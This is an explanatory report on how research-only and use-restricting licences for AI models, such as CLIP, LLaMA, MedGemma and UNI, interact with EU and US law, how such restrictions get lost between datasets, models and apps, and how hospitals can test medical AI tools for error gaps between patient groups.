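OpenAI based its limits on CLIP's use on its own bias tests. It had CLIP sort photographs of faces into categories that included crimes and non-human animals, and found significant disparities by race and gender, which changed with the list of categories. Users can create a new classifier by typing new labels, so a test with one list doesn't show how CLIP will behave with another. This is a good reason to test each application separately. OpenAI excluded surveillance and facial recognition regardless of how well the model performed, because there were no agreed standards for testing whether such uses are fair.

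Even so, the licence in CLIP's code repository allows commercial use, as a reply in *Question regarding CLIP's model open-sourceness and commerciality* points out. Developers of later models borrowed the warning. For example, a Hugging Face model card for PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology, repeats it almost word for word.

Meta released its first LLaMA language models in February 2023 and reviewed each application for access individually. The licence allowed only non-commercial research and also banned commercial use of text the models generated. Meta said it wanted to prevent misuse. In the model card, it reported tests for social bias and told users not to build applications on the models without further work on the risks.

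Five months later, Llama 2 came with a licence that allowed commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. A separate policy prohibited some uses, including unlawful discrimination in employment and the unlicensed practice of medicine. Meta now restricted uses rather than choosing users, and it kept this approach for Llama 3.1. *MeditronFO* lists a newer model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, from a Hugging Face account called "meta-models", under an ordinary open-source licence.

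Llama 2 was trained on web text, as the first LLaMA was, so the change of licence can hardly mean that the stereotypes were gone. The first licence still restricts medical language models built on LLaMA, including ChatDoctor and PMC-LLaMA.

Google allows commercial use of MedGemma, its current medical models. Under the *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), a company may adapt MedGemma and sell the result if it passes the use restrictions on to its customers and seeks authorisation from health regulators where necessary. It must not use the model in any way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. Google can end the agreement if it thinks this likely, and the company must then delete every copy. The company must also cover Google's costs if its use of the model injures someone.

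The agreement doesn't mention bias or validation, but Google addresses validation elsewhere. Its documentation says that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade", and HLTH (2025) quotes Google as saying that developers need to validate the model for their intended use. A company that didn't test the model's performance by sex or race would be ignoring Google's advice, but it might not be breaking the main agreement.

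Teams that combine models have to follow the strictest terms. *OncoTriad-QA* (2026) uses MedSigLIP for scans and UNI for tissue slides. Google's terms would let a company sell a product based on MedSigLIP, but a product that used both models would also need permission from UNI's developers.

### Where research ends under EU law

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to a model or system that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing on other systems before they reach the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory that runs an experimental encoder on stored tissue slides can therefore be exempt. If a company builds a cancer test or a recruitment tool on the same encoder, the exemption doesn't cover the product, regardless of the encoder's licence. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work,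 so a drug company's laboratory can qualify even though UNI's licence wouldn't let it use the model.

Article 10 of the Act sets data rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, many systems used in law enforcement, and medical devices that need an outside assessment. A provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on, and take account of where it will be used. A company that trained an X-ray tool on patients in Boston, Illinois and India would have to ask whether those data suit patients in Portugal. If it built the tool on someone else's encoder, it might be unable to assess the pretraining data without the original developer's help.

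These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm VdA. The law that postponed them, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also makes some bias tests easier by widening the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Comparing error rates by ethnicity, for example, requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects.

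Until August 2028, the more important distinction for a hospital is in the EU's older medical device rules, which already apply. Software counts as a medical device under them when its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Most diagnostic software then needs approval from an independent body before a company can sell it.

### American rules on medical software

In US law, too, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but kept software that analyses medical images under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation. An X-ray tool like DeepHealth's therefore needs FDA clearance. An encoder that returns a list of numbers has no diagnostic purpose until someone gives it one, so its developer may want to state in writing that it's for research.

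That statement helps, but the FDA can also consider how a company advertises, designs and distributes its product. A developer that labelled an encoder "for research only" but advertised it to hospitals as a way to detect cancer could still be selling a medical device.

Research involving patients has its own rules. The FDA exempts a study of an experimental diagnostic tool from most of its requirements for device studies only if the study meets certain conditions, including that doctors confirm the tool's diagnosis by an established method. Google's terms for MedGemma similarly count some research as clinical use, which they define as any use in diagnosis or treatment, "including as part of a research study".

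FDA clearance doesn't guarantee that an AI device has equal error rates across groups of patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies report how well a device works for different groups. Companies don't have to follow a draft recommendation, although FDA reviewers may question a company that ignores it.

### What the limit is meant to achieve

The case for a research-only period is that people can find a model's errors before anybody depends on its output. The tool from the first section missed 50 of 200 women with a collapsed lung. If a hospital used it to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, the women it missed would wait longer. When researchers run it on stored X-rays, its misses don't delay anyone's care, because doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patients.

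The same approach works outside medicine. An employer can run a recruitment model on old applications without using its scores to reject anyone, and researchers can test face recognition on volunteers before the police use it on a suspect. A hospital can go further with a silent trial, in which the tool analyses new patients' scans but doctors don't see the results. This tests the tool on the hospital's current patients and scanners, although it can't show how doctors would react to the tool's mistakes.

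A non-commercial licence is a crude way to create such a period. The standard Creative Commons terms prohibit uses mainly for commercial advantage or payment, so under those terms alone a charity could arguably use an untested encoder to screen patients for free. A company that wanted to test the encoder on stored slides from ten countries would need permission, although its test would put no patient at risk. The terms for UNI and H-Optimus-1 add limits on use that rule out the charity's screening, but the company would still need permission for its test.

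The licences also don't require the testing that would justify the wait. UNI's users must describe their research before they get access, but they don't have to compare errors between patient groups or report any gap they find. An encoder can therefore stay under an academic-use licence for years without anyone learning which patients it makes more errors on.

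## Do academic-use limits hold, and what could replace them?

An academic-use licence doesn't protect anyone if product developers never see it or ignore it. Researchers have traced such licences from datasets to models to apps and found that most of the restrictions are lost along the way. Limits seem to hold better when the original provider controls access, but controlling access doesn't show whether a model is safe to use on people.

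### Three face datasets

The first large study of the problem, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), examined 946 papers that cited three collections of pictures of people, or material derived from them. The collections were Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007; MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs; and DukeMTMC, camera footage of people at Duke University. Microsoft and the Duke researchers withdrew their datasets in April 2019, after critics objected to how they had collected the pictures and how others were using them.

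Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020, which suggests about 270 and 365 in total. Most of these uses were through derived datasets, several of which still contained the original images. Some researchers may not have known why the originals were withdrawn. Microsoft told a reporter that "the research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's creators apologized, but not through any official channel.

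The three datasets had 41 derivatives between them. Just over half made a new application possible, such as recognising people in face masks, and seven added labels such as gender, race or "attractiveness". The derivatives also included pretrained models. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 GitHub repositories offering models pretrained on it kept that restriction. The other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use.

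It was unclear whether those 18 broke the rules, because the terms might not have covered models trained on the photographs. ImageNet's terms were unclear in the same way. A company would fairly clearly break them by training a commercial model on ImageNet, but it could get much the same thing by downloading a model that somebody else had trained on ImageNet. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, included such models. Its representative said that the weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but gave no official answer.

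Peng and colleagues call their evidence of actual commercial use anecdotal. It came largely from online discussions, and a permissive label doesn't prove that a company used the model. They also noticed that DukeMTMC's ban on commercial use wouldn't cover a police force, whose use of the data could do as much harm as a company's.

### How a restriction disappears

Suppose a university releases photographs of skin lesions for academic use only.

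1. A volunteer uploads a copy to a hosting site and leaves the licence field empty, or fills in the licence of the code that came with the photographs.
2. A developer trains an encoder on the copy and releases it under an open-source licence. The encoder contains no photographs, so the developer assumes that the university's terms don't apply.
3. A company checks the encoder's licence, finds no restriction and sells an app built on it.
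4. The university closes the project's web page, which was the only place that stated the original terms.

Nobody in this chain needs to have acted in bad faith.

Good evidence supports the first step. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning back to the terms their creators had set. GitHub, Hugging Face and the catalogue Papers with Code gave no licence for 69% to 72% of them. The researchers' own search reduced that share to about 30%. The table shows how Hugging Face labelled the datasets whose terms the researchers could establish.

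| Creator's terms | Datasets | Labelled as open to commercial use | No licence given | Labelled as non-commercial or academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| Non-commercial only | 352 | 113 | 152 | 87 |
| Academic only | 80 | 9 | 65 | 6 |

Of the 432 restricted datasets, 122 (28%) looked free for commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often confused the licence for the code with the licence for the data. The 28% figure is disputable, though, because the researchers counted OpenAI's terms as non-commercial. Those terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to build competing models, and may not bind people who got the output from someone else.

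Even a correctly copied licence can leave out restrictions set by the data's sources. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found non-commercial licences on datasets holding 21% of the text, 26% of the speech and 33% of the video it audited. Including the terms of the websites and AI models that the data came from raised the shares to 99.8%, 78% and 99%.

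For the next two steps, Jewitt and colleagues compared licences on Hugging Face and GitHub in 2025. Non-commercial licences carried over from training data to model in 20.7% of cases, and from model to app in 6.7%. At those rates, only about 1.4% of the restrictions would remain after both steps. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, carried over in 82.8% of cases at the first step and 91.9% at the second.

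*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to app. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, every type of restrictive licence survived to the app less than 7% of the time. For example, none of the 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset that prohibits commercial use, passed on that restriction.

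These figures are based on licence labels and don't show how many apps broke the law. An app's licence may cover only its own code, while the app downloads a restricted model separately under the model's own terms. In 2025 Jewitt and colleagues judged that 35.5% of the links between models and apps broke the model's licence, but only 3.2% of the same links were conflicts under the European Union's compatibility rules. They argue that the EU's rules don't account for licences written specially for AI. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* describes 60 apparent conflicts that researchers reported to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight at the time of writing. The number of real violations is therefore uncertain, but information is still lost, because someone who reads only the app's label will rarely learn that a restriction existed.

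A careful team can still recover the original data's terms. *RadGenome-Anatomy* (2026) describes a set of labelled chest X-rays derived from a permissively licensed dataset of CT scans. That dataset was built on CT-RATE, whose terms allow only academic, research and educational use. The team followed CT-RATE's stricter terms and didn't redistribute its scans. CT-RATE controls access, so people who want the scans have to accept its terms themselves. Peng and colleagues recommend case-by-case approval for riskier datasets, and licences that state whether they cover trained models.

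Controlled access can fail too. Someone put the restricted weights of Meta's first LLaMA models on a public file-sharing network within about a week of their announcement.

### Licences that forbid particular uses

A ban on commercial use blocks many harmless products and may permit harmful government uses, as with DukeMTMC. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) instead forbid specific uses, whoever the user is. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that developers could use such clauses to make ethical guidelines legally enforceable.

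An online tool for writing these licences offers ten mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. They rule out uses such as deceiving people, breaking the law and spreading malware, and some AI licences also rule out surveillance or medical decisions. Developers can combine the clauses with permission for commercial use (OpenRAIL) or with a research-only limit (ResearchRAIL). According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, people made 308 licences with the tool in 14 months. ResearchRAIL was the most popular type, so many of these developers evidently wanted both the clauses and the research-only limit.

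McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that about 40,000 software and model repositories had licences of this kind by the end of 2023. They call for standard wording, with room for special clauses in fields such as medicine. By May 2025, 12.1% of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face had such licences. This figure includes the company licences for Llama and Gemma, which also list forbidden uses.

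The clauses get dropped in the same way as academic limits. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that of 321 apps that use StarCoder, a model for writing code, and have a known licence, 314 omit its use restrictions from their own licence. A developer also has no reliable way to see what people do with a downloaded model. Software can detect that a program contains StarCoder, but not that somebody is using the program for surveillance.

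Developers almost never enforce use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order over such terms as of December 2024, although some had suspended accounts. When people openly used image generators to make fake sexual pictures of real people, in breach of the licences, the lawsuit came from San Francisco's city attorney, not from the developers.

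Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers would win in the US. A licence normally gives permission to use something that copyright protects, and copyright requires a human author. A training program produces a model's weights, so there may be nothing to license. The terms could still work as a contract, but a contract wouldn't bind someone who got a copy from a friend and never agreed to it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) confirms that no precedent has settled the copyright question. It adds that a developer who releases a model under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, cannot legally impose a separate list of forbidden uses.

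Untested terms can still influence cautious companies. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats the licence as the first thing to check before adopting a model. The terms may therefore deter the companies most likely to test a model properly, while having little effect on careless ones.

Even perfect enforcement would do little about accidental bias. A hospital whose X-ray tool misses more disease in women isn't deceiving or spying on anyone, and may not know about the problem.

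### What the limits cost

Research can shape practice even when its terms forbid commercial use or no one has tested it on the people affected. LFW began as an academic benchmark for face recognition. Only three of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 were for commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Companies advertised their scores, although the dataset covered many groups of people poorly. Its creators added a warning in 2019, 12 years after releasing it.

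Medical research has a similar weakness. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that the data for such competitions often lack basic details such as patients' age and sex. A model can therefore win without anyone knowing which patients it fails on. A research-only release gives others time to test for these failures, but it helps only if someone does the testing.

Small hospitals and companies also lose access. More than 80% of the competition tasks substantially restricted reuse of their data, often in ambiguous terms. Among the text datasets that Mahari and colleagues studied, those limited to non-commercial or academic use covered twice as many tasks on average as those open to companies, and drew on more sources. A large company can negotiate for permission or risk a lawsuit, while a small one may have to use narrower data. But developers can sell commercial access,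 and models such as MedGemma already allow commercial use. Small hospitals may also be the least able to test a model, so easier access wouldn't necessarily help their patients.

The loss of outside audits is the hardest consequence of these limits to justify. Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research. An auditing firm that charges for its work may not be able to use a non-commercial model at all, and a journalist without an institutional email address can't register for UNI. University researchers can still run tests. A developer could solve most of the problem by allowing anyone, paid or not, to test the model for errors and publish the results, without affecting its own right to sell the model.

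### Testing a model where it will be used

A hospital could test a model on its own patients instead of asking whether the licence allows the use. Recent guidance covers much of what it would need. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out the STANDING Together recommendations, which call for open reporting of a dataset's limits and biases and for developers to look actively for ways bias could enter. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, more than 350 people from 58 countries took part in four rounds of voting on the recommendations. This shows broad agreement among those consulted, but not that the recommendations reduce harm. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain how to test an existing model on new patients, from assembling the data to judging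 whether the model is clinically useful.

For an X-ray tool, the hospital would start by writing down which patients the tool will be used for and what it will be used to decide. For example, the hospital might use it for adults in the emergency department, on all three of its scanners, and only to decide which X-rays radiologists read first. It would then fix the decision threshold, run the tool on stored X-rays from these patients, and count missed disease and false alarms in each group. The diagnoses used to check the tool should come from doctors' review or follow-up tests where possible, not from software that reads the reports.

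The test needs enough ill patients in each group. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a false negative rate of 20% in one group against 10% in another. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 below come from the normal distribution and correspond to those two choices. The number of ill patients needed in each group is roughly

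$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\,(0.16+0.09)}{0.01} = 196$$

where *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.1. A smaller test would often miss the gap.

| Ill patients in each group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 200 | 81% |
| 400 | 98% |

Healthy patients don't count towards these numbers. If 2% of patients have the disease, it takes 10,000 patients in each group to find 200 who are ill. If one group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, a random sample would have to include 200,000 people. The hospital can avoid this by searching its records for confirmed cases, or by pooling data with similar hospitals. If it has thousands of ill patients from the larger group, and so knows that group's rate almost exactly, about 86 from the smaller group are enough. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 10% against 15%, would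 take about 680 ill patients in each group.

An older rule of thumb sets a lower minimum. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events (such as deaths or diagnoses), and ideally 200 or more, across the whole test rather than in each group. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that simulations tailored to the model gave more reliable sample sizes than such rules.

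If the test finds a gap, the hospital can adjust the threshold, fine-tune the model on more suitable data or choose another model. It then has to repeat the test on patients whose data it didn't use for the correction. If the gap remains, the hospital shouldn't use the tool for that group, and it may have to give up the tool altogether.

Testing continues after release, because patients, scanners and software change. Disease that the tool misses is easy to overlook, since nobody may look again at an X-ray it left unmarked. Radiologists therefore have to read every X-ray eventually, or at least a random sample of the unmarked ones.

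The hospital also needs to decide in advance when to switch the tool off. Suppose the limit is missing more than 20% of ill patients in any group. In a group with 20 ill patients a month, a tool with a true miss rate of 10% has a 4% chance of exceeding that limit in a given month and a 41% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year. If the hospital waits until it has 100 cases, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1 in 1,000, but a real problem could continue for five months. A sensible compromise is to review the cases after one bad month and switch the tool off if the larger count confirms the problem, or sooner if the errors are severe.

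Published tests often fall short of this. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* reviews seven studies of eye-care technology, and only two of them tested an AI model on patients from elsewhere. One included 761 patients in Brazil. The other included 103 patients at four hospitals, which is too few to compare error rates between groups with any confidence.

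Two older cases show what testing can achieve, though neither involved a pretrained model of the kind described here. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis warning system at the University of Michigan's hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the system, which was made by the company Epic. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

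In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested software that chose patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the software predicted medical costs and the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers changed what the software predicted, and the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. They calculated this reduction from patient records, so it shows that the scores improved but not whether patients' health did.
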